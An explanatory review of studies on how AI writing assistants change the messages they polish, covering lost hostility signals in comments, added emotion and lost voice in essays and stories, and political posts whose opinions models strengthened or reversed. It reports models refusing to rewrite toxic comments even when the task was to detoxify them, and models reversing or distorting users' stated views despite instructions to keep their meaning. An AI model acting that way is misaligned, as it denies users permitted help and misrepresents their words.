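People who know that a sender had AI help seem to trust the text less. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants judged how well an apology or an accusation indicated a warm or a cold sender, and they treated a message as weaker evidence when it had an AI label. This caution protects readers from a wrong conclusion, but it doesn't show them which senders were hostile. Most recipients won't be cautious anyway. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), people who heard nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions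 of a sender as people who knew that a human had written the whole message.

### What the polishers removed, and what they refused

Chen and Chen argue that a polisher removes what style guides call excess, and that people commonly express hostility through that excess. They counted how often polishing removed each feature from messages that contained it. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of these messages, profanity from 82%, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers such as "really" from 65%, but first-person pronouns from only 5%. Qwen3-14B removed profanity from 26% and exclamation marks from 8%, which fits its much smaller losses.

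The explanation is plausible, but these figures don't prove it. A direct test would put the swear words back into the polished comments and check whether the reader's accuracy returned. Profanity alone has a rank correlation of 0.46 with the toxicity scores, compared with 0.830 for the trained reader, so much of the hostility must come from something other than swear words. For example, Llama also rewrote "some drunk moron," which contains no swear word.

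Politeness depends on what a polisher adds as well as what it removes. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that requests expressing gratitude scored 0.87 above the average and those with "could you" or "would you" scored 0.47 above it, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.7. One of their examples of a blunt request is "So can you retrieve it or not?" If a polisher turned it into "Could you please retrieve it? Thank you", the request would probably move from the rude end of the scale to the polite end, even though the polisher had deleted hardly any words for being rude.

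Llama refused to rewrite 7.5% of the toxicity comments, almost all of them at the hostile end, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.1% of any collection. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini also declined to rephrase some toxic texts, even though the task was to remove the toxicity. Chen and Chen left refusals out of the retention figures. When they counted each refusal as the message the recipient got, Llama's toxicity retention fell from 42% to 31%.

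The conclusion that refusals silence the most extreme senders instead of softening their messages would be true of a tool that rewrites messages automatically and sends the result. But a person using a chatbot would see the refusal and could send the original. The angriest messages would then be the only ones to arrive with all their hostility intact, and the reader could identify their writers more easily because everyone else would sound milder.

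### Four requests

Besides their main request, Chen and Chen tried asking the model to correct only the grammar, to make the message more professional, or to keep its tone. In the last case, they told the model to preserve the message's "exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity", including how angry or polite it sounded. The table shows the percentage of text changed and how much politeness and toxicity remained for the most and least careful models.

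| Request | Qwen3-14B: changed | Politeness | Toxicity | Llama-3.1-8B: changed | Politeness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 3 | 99 | 100 | 6 | 99 | 98 |
| Polish | 10 | 97 | 94 | 36 | 67 | 42 |
| Polish, keep the tone | 2 | 99 | 100 | 37 | 74 | 64 |
| More professional | 29 | 81 | 60 | 63 | 42 | 28 |

The request to keep the tone is much more explicit than the Warwick team's instruction to preserve sentiment, and it helped. But Qwen3-14B changed only 2% of the text, even less than when asked only to correct grammar, so a user who wanted a clearer message with the same anger would have got back nearly the same message. Llama still changed as much as before but kept 64% of the toxicity signal instead of 42%. It also refused fewer of the toxicity comments when told to keep the anger, 1.1% against 7.5% under the plain request.

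Chen and Chen argue that a model can't do much better, because careless writing and hostile writing look the same. "WHERE IS MY REFUND!!!" might come from a furious customer or from someone who always types that way. This seems right for capitals and punctuation, but less so for insults. "You useless people" is hostile whoever types it, and a model could correct the spelling around the insult without removing it. The difference between 42% and 64% at the same amount of editing also shows that an instruction can affect what a model changes as well as how much.

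Larger models respond only partly to this kind of instruction. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on improving personal stories. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average stylistic change by 32%.

The professional request caused the largest losses, but a user who asks for a professional tone will usually expect the swearing to go. The toxicity scores can't show whether the complaint also came to sound less serious. A deployed tool can even make a message more intense. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) lists rewrites by the tools built into Apple's devices. In professional mode, they sharpened "I felt anger at the end of a telephone call" into a sentence about "intense anger", while "I am feeling grouchy" only became stiffer, as "I am experiencing a state of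 discontent".

### Sorting a queue by hostility

Platforms often use a program to score comments and have moderators start with the worst. Chen and Chen simulated this with a pool of senders, a random half of whom had polished their comments with Llama. The trained reader then ranked all the senders by toxicity. Among those who truly belonged in the most toxic tenth, it correctly placed 73% of the senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished.

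In a pool of 1,000 comments, that means the 100 that moderators check first would include about 37 of the 50 worst unaided comments and 3 of the 50 worst polished ones. The other 60 would be less hostile comments, nearly all unaided, because polished comments of any kind tend to get low scores. Someone who writes a fairly rude comment without help would therefore attract more attention than someone who writes a much worse one and polishes it.

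NDCG, a standard measure of overall ranking quality, barely reflects the problem. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most toxic comments are ranked first. It fell only from 0.89 with no polishing to 0.85 when half the senders polished, and to 0.68 when everyone did. Because NDCG gives partial credit for comments that are nearly as bad as the ones they displace, a platform that monitored only this number could miss a large unfairness between two groups of users.

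Whether the 6% counts as a failure depends on the moderator's purpose. Borkan and colleagues define toxicity by its effect on a conversation, and a comment without its insult no longer has that effect. If the aim is to keep a forum civil, removing the insult before the comment is posted serves that aim. But an employer investigating a pattern of harassment, or a support team trying to spot customers who are about to lose patience, needs to know how hostile the sender is. Chen and Chen note that polishing gives senders some privacy, and that someone could use their measurements to tune a tool for hiding hostility from moderators.

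The simulation also makes assumptions that real platforms may not meet. It uses the most destructive polisher, and the share it polishes, half, is high compared with Cui's figures for X and Reddit. Real users also don't polish at random. People who type in a rage may be the least likely to stop and ask for help, which would leave the worst comments easy to find. People who have had comments removed before, however, have a reason to polish. Chen and Chen also sampled comments to include plenty of extreme ones. Raters judged only 8% of the full collection toxic, so the top tenth of an ordinary comment section would include some fairly harmless remarks.

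Many sites will soon have to choose a new program for scoring comments. *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of Perspective, the widely used scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Publishers comparing replacements could score the same comments before and after running them through a few polishing tools, and see which program's ranking changes least.

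### Larger models and human readers

The large losses come mainly from Llama-3.1-8B, which was released in 2024. Qwen3-14B kept between 94% and 105% of every social signal under the main request. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B is as large as Llama-3.1-8B and kept 90% of the toxicity signal. Llama edits more heavily when asked for a light polish, presumably because of its training. Even Qwen3-14B lost 40% of the toxicity signal when the request led it to change more of the text.

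Newer and much larger models still edit heavily. All three models that van Nuenen tested changed the style of the stories in the same direction, but Gemini 3.1 Pro changed it more than twice as much as GPT-5.4. The tests measured features such as vocabulary and punctuation, so they don't show whether a leading model of 2026 would hide a commenter's hostility. Until someone runs the toxicity test on the models inside popular email and messaging programs, the 42% is best taken as what a polisher can do. Users have no easy way to know which kind of polisher their program contains.

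All the messages were in English, and each was polished without the conversation around it. Chen and Chen also name the lack of human readers as a limitation. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this. In that study, 10,017 people in the UK rated political opinion paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. The same writers seemed less angry (by 3.7 points out of 100), less disgusted (by 3.5) and friendlier (by 4.5) when they had help from Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Ratings of the AI-assisted paragraphs also varied less on most of the 29 qualities.

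So human readers noticed the same kind of change, though it was far smaller than Llama's effect on toxic comments. Much of the difference is probably because volunteers explaining their views on public policy have little reason to insult anyone, so there was less hostility to remove. The comparison is also imperfect because the models often worked from a writer's bullet points, or just a rating of agreement, instead of a finished paragraph. When the models did get the paragraph, the average change in readers' impressions was about half as large.

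Chen and Chen had to assume that senders pass on the polished message unchanged, though a real sender could put the anger back. But when Röttger and colleagues asked writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, the writers changed it only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were minor.

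## Essays and personal stories: more emotional words, less of the writer

Student essays and personal stories contain few insults, so a model that rewrites them has little hostility to remove. In most experiments it adds emotional words instead. It also uses contractions and "I" less often, and sometimes removes the writer's opinion.

### Student essays about self-driving cars

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, 86 university students each wrote an opinion piece for or against self-driving cars. An expert commented on every draft, and the students then revised their work. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Marwa Abdulhai, Isadora White and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' revisions provide a human baseline, which the Warwick study of climate tweets lacked.

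The researchers counted emotional words with the NRC lexicon. The table shows the percentage change in how often each kind of word appeared after a general request to revise the essay.

| | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words | under 5 either way | +37 to +54 |
| Negative words | under 5 either way | +24 to +38 |
| Words of trust | under 5 either way | +17 to +53 |
| Adjectives | under 5 either way | +57 to +90 |
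| Pronouns | under 5 either way | −40 to −60 |

These changes are large, but smaller than Abdulhai and colleagues suggest in their introduction, where they write that the models roughly doubled the use of both positive and negative language. They measured a rise of about half at most. In their abstract, they also overstate a result about scientific peer review. They write that reviews by models gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews, but the averages they report are 4.43 and 4.13.

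They also tried four other requests: correct the grammar, finish the essay from its first paragraph, expand on its ideas, and make "minimal edits". According to the appendix, the "minimal edits" prompt told the models to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits the essay's length but not the amount of change. On a measure of how far the mix of words shifts, where 0 means no shift, the students' own revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3. Claude scored 0.48 when asked to revise the essay and 0.57 under the "minimal edits" prompt. This result therefore doesn't show that models ignore a request for small changes.

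The grammar request is a better test, but in the main experiment the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. With those comments, Gemini's grammar edits shifted the essays' embeddings by 0.033 and GPT-5 mini's by 0.042. Without them, the shifts were 0.012 and 0.013. Most of the shift probably came from the models acting on the comments, and the small remainder fits Chen and Chen's finding that grammar-only requests change very little.

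Even a grammar edit can reverse a writer's reasoning. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer follows. The new version is also more formal, without "perks" and "cons", and more definite, without "perhaps". It ends with a hope to "truly reap their advantages". The researchers chose this passage as an illustration and don't report how often such reversals happened.

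### Essays about money and happiness

In another experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write unaided and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. They classed 27 of the 55 as heavy users and 28 as light users. The light users estimated that the model had written less than 40% of their text, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of them refused to let it write any of the essay.

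GPT-4o then judged whether each essay argued for, argued against or was neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. This increase is relative, so if 30% of unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be.

The experiment randomized access to the model, but people decided how much to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more inclined to let a chatbot write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. The safer comparison is between everyone who had access and everyone who didn't. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as unaided writers, that comparison would show a rise of about 34% in neutral essays, since heavy users made up about half of the group. With 100 people, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

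The chat records also show that some heavy users chose a balanced position. One asked the model for an introduction arguing that money meets basic needs but can't bring true happiness. The essay may represent that person's opinion well, but they had first asked the model for ideas, and many of its suggestions were balanced.

People who relied heavily on a language model rated their essays as much less in their own voice, and somewhat less creative, than unaided writers rated theirs. But they were about as satisfied with their essays as unaided writers were, and found them about as hard to write. People who notice that a text doesn't sound like them may therefore use it anyway.

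In one of the paper's sample essays, an unaided writer admits to never having been very rich, then declares that "Money has never and will never lead to happiness". Both essays by heavy users instead cite the same research finding, that happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000. One of them ends by recommending "a holistic journey" that includes "the deep richness of personal connections and meaningful experiences".

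Even light use of a model can make a claim less firm. One participant's draft said "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". After two rounds of the model's suggestions, the final essay said money is "not strictly necessary". The participant had also adopted the model's opening almost word for word, so light users did not always write independently of it.

### How emotional words can increase while the opinion fades

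The researchers measured the rise in emotional words only in the car essays and the rise in neutral essays only in the money essays. The two results are compatible because counting emotional words doesn't show whose feelings they describe. For example, "These vehicles inspire both hope and fear" contains two or three emotional words but takes no side, while "These cars shouldn't be on the road" takes a firm side without using any.

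An essay that presents both sides describes benefits and harms, so it can gain positive and negative words at the same time. Suppose an essay has five positive and five negative words in every hundred, and both increase by the middle of the ranges in the table. It would then have about 7.3 positive and 6.6 negative words per hundred. The total rises by almost 40%, but the balance hardly changes. The essay would therefore seem more emotional if measured by its number of emotional words, even though its overall sentiment score would be almost the same.

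For example, one student's car essay opens with the "next thing" that "we are always looking for", mentions the film *Back to the Future*, and remarks that "the technology is actually here". When asked to expand on the draft, Gemini began with "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". It wrote that Google had turned "futuristic fiction into a tangible reality", and that the spread of the cars "presents a complex dual potential".

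"Relentless" is more charged than any word in the student's version, but the rewrite leaves out the "we", the film and the student's surprise that the cars exist. Neither version takes a side at this point, but the student sounds impressed, while "complex dual potential" could introduce any opinion. The rewrite has about ten adjectives in 56 words, compared with about four in the student's 70. Many of them, such as "tangible", "extensive" and "widespread", make the prose more formal without showing what the writer thinks.

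Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training may explain this combination. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, which could favor prose that persuades most readers, with more emotion and statistics, over prose that is faithful to one writer. The researchers didn't test this in their experiments. It also can't be the full explanation, because the climate tweets lost emotion when a chatbot trained in a similar way rephrased them.

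### Personal stories

First-person stories are a harder test, because much of what readers learn from them is how the events felt to the teller. Van Nuenen used 300 such stories averaging 244 words, including Reddit posts, written recollections and transcripts of oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story once with each of three prompts, for 2,700 rewrites in all. The prompts asked the model to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", or just to rewrite it.

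The table shows the main changes when the models were asked to improve the story, averaged across models. Each of the 13 stylistic features in the study changed in the same direction in every model.

| Feature | Change (%) |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326 |
| Commas | +67 |
| Variety of vocabulary | +53 |
| Emotion words | +14 |
| Word length | +9 |
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "was" | −8 |
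| First-person pronouns | −9 |
| Contractions | −31 |

The word "improve" wasn't responsible for this. The plain request to rewrite produced changes that were 5% larger on average.

Emotion words increased much less here than in the car essays, perhaps because a story about a breakup already contains plenty of them. Much of the increase may be a side effect of formal style. If function words make up half of a story, cutting them by 8% raises the share of all other words, including emotion words, by about 8%. That would account for more than half of the 14% increase.

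In one Reddit post, a school leaver describes a breakup in long, breathless sentences that end with "I'm so lost and hurt and I can't stop crying". GPT-5.4 kept "lost", "hurt" and "crying", along with "absolutely broken" from earlier in the post. But it split the long sentences into short, orderly ones and changed "can't" to "cannot". Counting emotion words would show no loss in that sentence, although the writer sounds calmer.

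A formal rewrite can also be more forceful than the original. In an oral history, a health insurance executive advises listeners about career opportunities with "I wouldn't just shut yourself off". Gemini, asked only to rewrite, turned this casual suggestion into a more formal and earnest appeal, "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown".

Van Nuenen also measured how narrators relate to the events they describe. The rewrites had fewer verbs of action and perception, fewer words like "because", more hindsight phrases such as "looking back", and more abstract nouns. The narrator seems to have already thought the experience through, even if the original writer was still in the middle of it.

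### Asking a model to keep the writer's voice

The request to preserve voice and emotional tone cut the average change by about a third. The shift in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the shifts in first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes.

Contractions don't fit that conclusion. The models removed many of them under the general request, but under the voice-preserving request their average use barely changed, and GPT-5.4 and Claude added a few. A better explanation may be that some marks of voice are easier to keep than others. A model can keep "can't" without affecting the rest of the sentence, but whether it can keep "I" depends on how the sentence is built. When a model turns "I message them and ask" into a statement about kindness, the "I" is lost too.

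In one case, asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice seems to have backfired. The writer describes messaging a stranger who seemed worried on a chat server, and feeling "nothing but the purest form of happiness" at having made "someone's day better!" Claude added "Something inside me shifted" and described the writer as "genuinely, quietly happy". The rewrite has more emotional language than the original but drops the exclamation mark, and the writer now sounds thoughtful rather than excited.

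Asking Claude to preserve the writer's voice also made its rewrites more alike. Van Nuenen compared the spread of 58 stylistic features across the originals and across the rewrites. Under the general request, Claude reduced the spread of 78% of these features, by a median of 26%. When told to preserve the voice, it reduced the spread of 95% of them, by a median of 34%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little difference between the two requests. Claude may have a fixed style for expressive personal writing that the instruction led it to use more often, but the experiment can't confirm this.

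A matching test also indicates how much individual style survives. For each rewrite under the general request, a program used letter patterns and word length to find the most similar of the 300 originals. It picked the right story for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing. The test deliberately ignores what the stories are about, so a reader who knew the plots would do far better, but it shows that readers could rarely tell from style alone whose story it was.

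Oral histories lost the most contractions. Van Nuenen reports the losses as Cohen's d, the average change divided by its standard deviation, which was −1.15 for oral histories, −0.53 for Reddit posts and −0.11 for written recollections. The Reddit posts had more contractions to begin with, so a higher starting number alone doesn't explain the larger loss in oral histories.

The paper's supplement is less clear on this point. It shows that GPT-5.4 slightly increased contractions in Reddit posts and recollections but cut them in oral histories, and that Reddit posts changed most on a broader set of voice features. Both the paper and the supplement show oral histories losing contractions. This matters for archives because a transcript already lacks the speaker's tone and pauses, and contractions and words like "gonna" are among the few signs left of how the person talked.

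### Local news

Unlike personal essayists, journalists generally try to keep their own feelings out of their writing. In *LLMs Enhance Emotional Expression While Maintaining Analytical Depth in News Writing*, researchers had 11 models rewrite headlines and articles that a neighborhood news service in Milwaukee published between 2011 and 2023. The 3,623 original pieces gave 39,853 rewrites, one per model for each piece. Emotional expression rose in the headlines (d = 0.33) and much more in the articles (d = 0.83).

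If emotion scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.83 means that the average rewritten article is more emotional than about 80% of the originals. The figure for headlines is about 63%. The effect on headlines may be smaller because a headline has few words to change, and the journalist may have already chosen a strong one.

The researchers also found that the rewrites kept their analytical quality, and that some models improved it. "Analytical thinking" is a score in LIWC, a widely used word-counting program, and it is higher for formal, logically organized language. If the researchers used LIWC, the rewrites follow the same pattern as the student essays, with both more emotional words and more formal prose. The paper's title presents the added emotion as an enhancement. An editor might disagree, because a reporter who describes an eviction or a shooting in plain words has usually chosen to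 do so.

The news reports became more emotional and the climate tweets more neutral. Both results would make sense if models tend toward a moderate level of emotion, higher than that of a local news report and lower than that of an angry tweet. Contractions increased slightly in the more formal recollections and fell sharply in the oral histories, which suggests that models also tend toward a middle level of formality. However, the studies used different models, requests and measures, and nobody seems to have given one model texts ranging from unemotional to very angry to find the point at which it stops adding emotion and starts removing it.

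### What a rewritten text still shows about its writer

A rewrite that removes much of a writer's style should also make it harder to tell what kind of person the writer is. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues first checked how much variety disappears by having GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. Writing complexity varied 21% to 50% less afterwards, according to their summary. In one case, when Llama corrected the grammar of scientific papers, the variation rose by about 23%.

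They also looked for the same trend in published Reddit stories, local news and scientific abstracts. In all three, writing complexity varied less after ChatGPT's release. This is weaker evidence that AI caused the change, because the scientific abstracts were already becoming more uniform, and the amount of AI text in local news didn't reliably predict the decline in variety.

The classifiers that Sourati and colleagues used to guess writers' traits were never far above chance, so the six-point drop in their scores is larger than it sounds. The table gives the classifiers' scores on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100, and the share of their advantage over chance that they lost.

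| Trait | Chance | Originals | Rewrites | Advantage lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 24.4 | 35.1 | 26.0 | 85 |
| Moral values | 52.1 | 64.0 | 57.8 | 52 |
| Empathy | 54.1 | 65.7 | 60.3 | 47 |
| Political party | 49.0 | 66.4 | 59.1 | 42 |
| Personality | 51.4 | 65.8 | 60.2 | 39 |
| Gender | 49.5 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 36 |

After a rewrite, these classifiers could barely guess a writer's age group, but more than half of the gender signal remained.

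Once texts had been rewritten, the classifiers more often mistook their writers for older people, men and Democrats, and for people with stronger moral concerns. They also rated the writers as less empathic, except on a scale of personal distress. That exception fits Chen and Chen's finding that polished messages read as more distressed. A younger Republican who uses a model to tidy up a text may therefore look older and more liberal to a program that profiles writers. All three models are several years old, and newer ones might skew the results differently.

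According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, rewriting preserved the link between negative-emotion words and neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel distress. It weakened the links between pronouns and extraversion and between words about the future and age. This fits the pattern in the essays and stories, where rewrites kept emotional vocabulary but often dropped "I".

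The division isn't perfect, since the link between "I" and openness to new experience also survived. Sourati and colleagues mostly report whether each link was still statistically significant, not how much weaker it became. Still, if the writer may have used a chatbot, a psychologist who estimates personality from word counts has more reason to distrust a low extraversion score than a high neuroticism score.

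## Political posts: opinions made stronger, weaker or reversed

A post about gun control or abortion takes a side, so a rewrite can change the opinion it expresses as well as its emotion. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, essays by heavy users of a model were more often neutral. When models improved political posts, they tended to push the posts toward one side, and on some topics they reversed the position of many posts.

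The evidence comes from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, which Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute first released in May 2026. They asked nine models to improve existing tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They also asked the models to draft posts from single-sentence arguments about abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control, marijuana, the minimum wage, nuclear energy or school uniforms. People had already labelled every tweet and argument as for or against its topic.

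Eight of the nine models were open models, which anyone can download, from the Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen and GPT families. The ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. A standing instruction told each model to "make posts clear and concise while keeping the user's voice and meaning". For a tweet, the user asked the model to improve it, make it more engaging or write a more polished version. Each model answered each request five times, giving 15 rewrites of each text from each model.

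### Scoring an opinion from 0 to 1

The researchers scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) with five embedding models. For each topic, a program averaged the embeddings of texts labelled "in favor" and did the same for those labelled "against". It then measured the cosine similarity of a new text to each average, f and a, and calculated

score = e^(f/T) / (e^(f/T) + e^(a/T))

where T is a constant, tuned on 40 labelled texts per topic, that sets how far a small difference in similarity moves the score. The final score is a weighted average over the five models. It put 87% of the tweets on the correct side, ranging from 82% for feminism to 92% for climate change.

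This score measures how confident the program is about which side a text takes, not how strongly the text takes it. For example, "I support abortion rights" is mild but easy to classify, while a bitter joke on the same side may be much more intense but harder to classify.

In one of the printed pairs, a feminist tweeted that "wanting and trying to make this world a better place for everyone" must be what "makes me ugly". Llama-3.1-8B changed this to "I'm proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive" and called the writer "unapologetically beautiful". The score rose from 0.704 to 0.965, which raises the odds that the post is feminist from about 2.4:1 to about 28:1.

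The rewrite states the opinion more firmly, but it changes the tone from wounded to cheerful. The original was a sarcastic reply to people who call feminists ugly, and the rewrite removes both the sarcasm and any mention of those people. A follower would learn that the writer is a proud feminist but not that someone had insulted them.

### Which posts changed sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues define bias as the rewritten text's score minus the original's. Their main analysis includes only rewrites that stayed on the writer's side, because they reasoned that few people would post a text that contradicts their views. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, moved posts toward "in favor" on every tweet topic except atheism, so it strengthened most feminist posts and weakened most anti-feminist ones.

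The paper's appendix reports how often a rewrite reversed a tweet's opinion. The table gives those percentages for Gemma 3 12B and for GPT-5.6 Luna, which reversed the fewest tweets on most topics.

| | Against → for: Gemma | Against → for: Luna | For → against: Gemma | For → against: Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Improving tweets* | | | | |
| Feminism | 61 | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Climate change | 57 | 15 | 6 | 1 |
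| Abortion | 17 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Donald Trump | 8 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Atheism | 1 | 4 | 19 | 2 |
| *Drafting from an argument* | | | | |
| Abortion | 44 | 19 | 2 | 2 |
| Gun control | 32 | 21 | 0 | 1 |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Marijuana legalization | 26 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum wage | 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Death penalty | 0 | 2 | 22 | 11 |

Some of these changes reversed the opinion. One tweet asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3-32B turned this into praise for an older woman's "resilience, wisdom", and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985. Llama-3.1-8B changed a tweet tagged #AbortionIsMurder into one tagged #ProChoice.

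Other reversals are less clear, because the scoring program has no neutral category. An atheist tweeted that Jesus "wasn't real", and Gemma wrote instead that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today", whether or not one believes in his divinity. The program scored the result 0.108, firmly against atheism, although a reader might call it noncommittal. When the researchers later had to classify many neutral statements, they found these classifiers inadequate and used a language model instead. The reversal percentages therefore probably include many posts that only lost their opinion.

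The program may also wrongly label polite text as supportive. If a jeer is the only sign that a tweet opposes feminism, a model that removes it leaves a text about women and equality, which is closer to the average feminist post. Random errors can't explain why Gemma reversed 61% of anti-feminist tweets and almost no feminist ones, but a tendency to label tidy prose as feminist could explain part of the difference.

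To check the measure, the researchers used Gemma's system prompt to give it views ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The scores moved as expected, and the push in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed. The scoring program therefore responds to real changes in opinion, but it would take a set of human rewrites to test whether it gives an unbiased human rewrite the same score as the original.

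Political leaning and a tendency to sound positive, which also appeared in the climate tweets, probably both affect the direction of the changes. A simple liberal bias would not explain why Gemma also pushed tweets in Trump's favor. Making "this candidate is a disgrace" more upbeat brings it closer to praise, whoever the candidate is, and a more upbeat denial of God starts to sound like faith. But positivity doesn't easily explain why the models reversed 15% to 37% of arguments against gun control, which are easy to phrase positively as a defence of freedom.

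A model's stated opinion only roughly predicts how it will edit. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion a model expressed and the bias it introduced was 0.41. Models tended to express favorable opinions of atheism but introduce bias against it when editing.

### What the instruction to keep the meaning achieved

Every model was told to keep the user's voice and meaning, but these changes still happened. We can't tell from this experiment how much the instruction helped, because no model was run without it. The request to make a post "more engaging" also works against the instruction, since a firmer opinion is one way to engage readers.

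Models given the same instruction differed widely. Luna reversed 19% of anti-feminist tweets, against 52% for Llama-3.1-8B and 42% for Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models weren't always more faithful, as Qwen3-32B reversed 36% of these tweets and Qwen3-8B reversed 30%. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-20b, had the lowest reversal rate on feminism (17%) but the highest on gun control (37%). It also refused 9% of the tweet rewrites, while no other model refused more than 2%. The researchers excluded refusals, so the figures for gpt-oss-20b describe a somewhat milder set of posts.

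An instruction can also introduce a bias. X, formerly Twitter, has a button that asks its model Grok to explain a post. The explanation appears beside the post and doesn't rewrite it, but it may still change how readers see the opinion. The researchers ran X's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts and classified 1,170 of Grok's statements. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the statements supported the writer's side and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most supported the writer's side and 4% opposed it. The imbalance was no longer significant once the researchers removed a line, not shown to the button's users, that asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary".

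### The climate denier who called for climate action

A Mistral model turned a climate-hoax post into a climate-action message, according to the paper and to AInauten, a news site that summarized the Guardian's report on the study. The original told the United Nations "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING" and ended with #climatechangehoax. Ministral-3-8B changed this to "new research shows Arctic ice thinning even in summer" with #ClimateAction, and the score rose from 0.207 to 0.974. The model seems to have taken the mockery literally and replaced the hashtag that contradicted that reading.

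The researchers picked this example, but it isn't a rare case. Ministral reversed the opinion in 50% of its rewrites of climate-denying tweets. Judging by the published percentages, though, the collection seems to have only 26 such tweets, each rewritten 15 times, so a few ambiguous jokes could shift the figure a lot.

Other press accounts are less precise. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) describes a tool that "keeps your point, but tilts it", which understates the changes to climate deniers' posts. Christian Daily International's *AI editing tools could shift public opinion by quietly rewriting users' words* overstates the findings when its summary describes tools rewriting users' "political views". The experiment changed posts and involved no users.

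### From single posts to a population

To estimate the effect on public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a simulation. It builds on the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people in a network influence one another. Each person has an original opinion between 0 and 1 and updates their current one in rounds:

new opinion = λ · (original opinion) + (1 − λ) · (weighted average of the opinions they read)

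The number λ measures how stubborn people are. At 1, they ignore everyone else, and at 0, they have no attachment to their original view. The researchers added one step in which an AI tool alters each opinion before others read it.

In the simplest version, the tool turns an opinion x into m·x + (1 − m)·ν, which pulls it part of the way toward a fixed point ν. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.95, an opinion of 0.45 becomes 0.50, a one-off bias of 0.05. Readers then move a little toward what they read, the tool pulls their next posts further, and the process repeats until it settles. When everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion ends up shifted by the one-off bias multiplied by

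(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3, the multiplier is about 1.9, and a population that began at 0.45 ends at about 0.54, on the other side of the midpoint. With λ at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.9, and the same population ends just below the midpoint. Whether the network amplifies or dampens the tool's bias therefore depends mainly on how stubborn people are.

The researchers then simulated real networks, and the largest share of their results came from about 81,000 Twitter users. They replaced the simple formula with curves fitted to Gemma's rewrites and had the tool edit every post by a chosen share of users, often 60%. The average opinion moved in the direction of the tool's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. In the simple formula, a multiplier that large requires λ to be about 0.1 or less, meaning that in each round the opinions people read count at least nine times as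 much as their original one. The shift was largest where the population was nearly balanced and the tool favored the minority.

The direction of this result follows from the model's assumption that people always move toward what they read. If a tool shifts what they read, their opinions must shift the same way. The model leaves out people who hold their views more firmly after reading an opposing one, who distrust posts that sound like AI, or who correct a rewrite before posting it. Leaving out corrections may matter little, since writers seldom edited AI paragraphs in the study by Röttger and colleagues. In a variant where people use the tool less as their views become firmer, opinion still moved toward the tool's side, but there too, readers never moved away from a post.

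The size of the result is much less certain. The simulation treats the classifier's confidence as the strength of the opinion readers absorb, and it uses Gemma 3 12B, which reversed the opinion in far more tweets than Luna did. LinkedIn has also withdrawn the post-improving feature that the researchers used as their main real example. The simulation gives good reason to pay attention to a small, consistent bias, but it doesn't forecast real-world effects.

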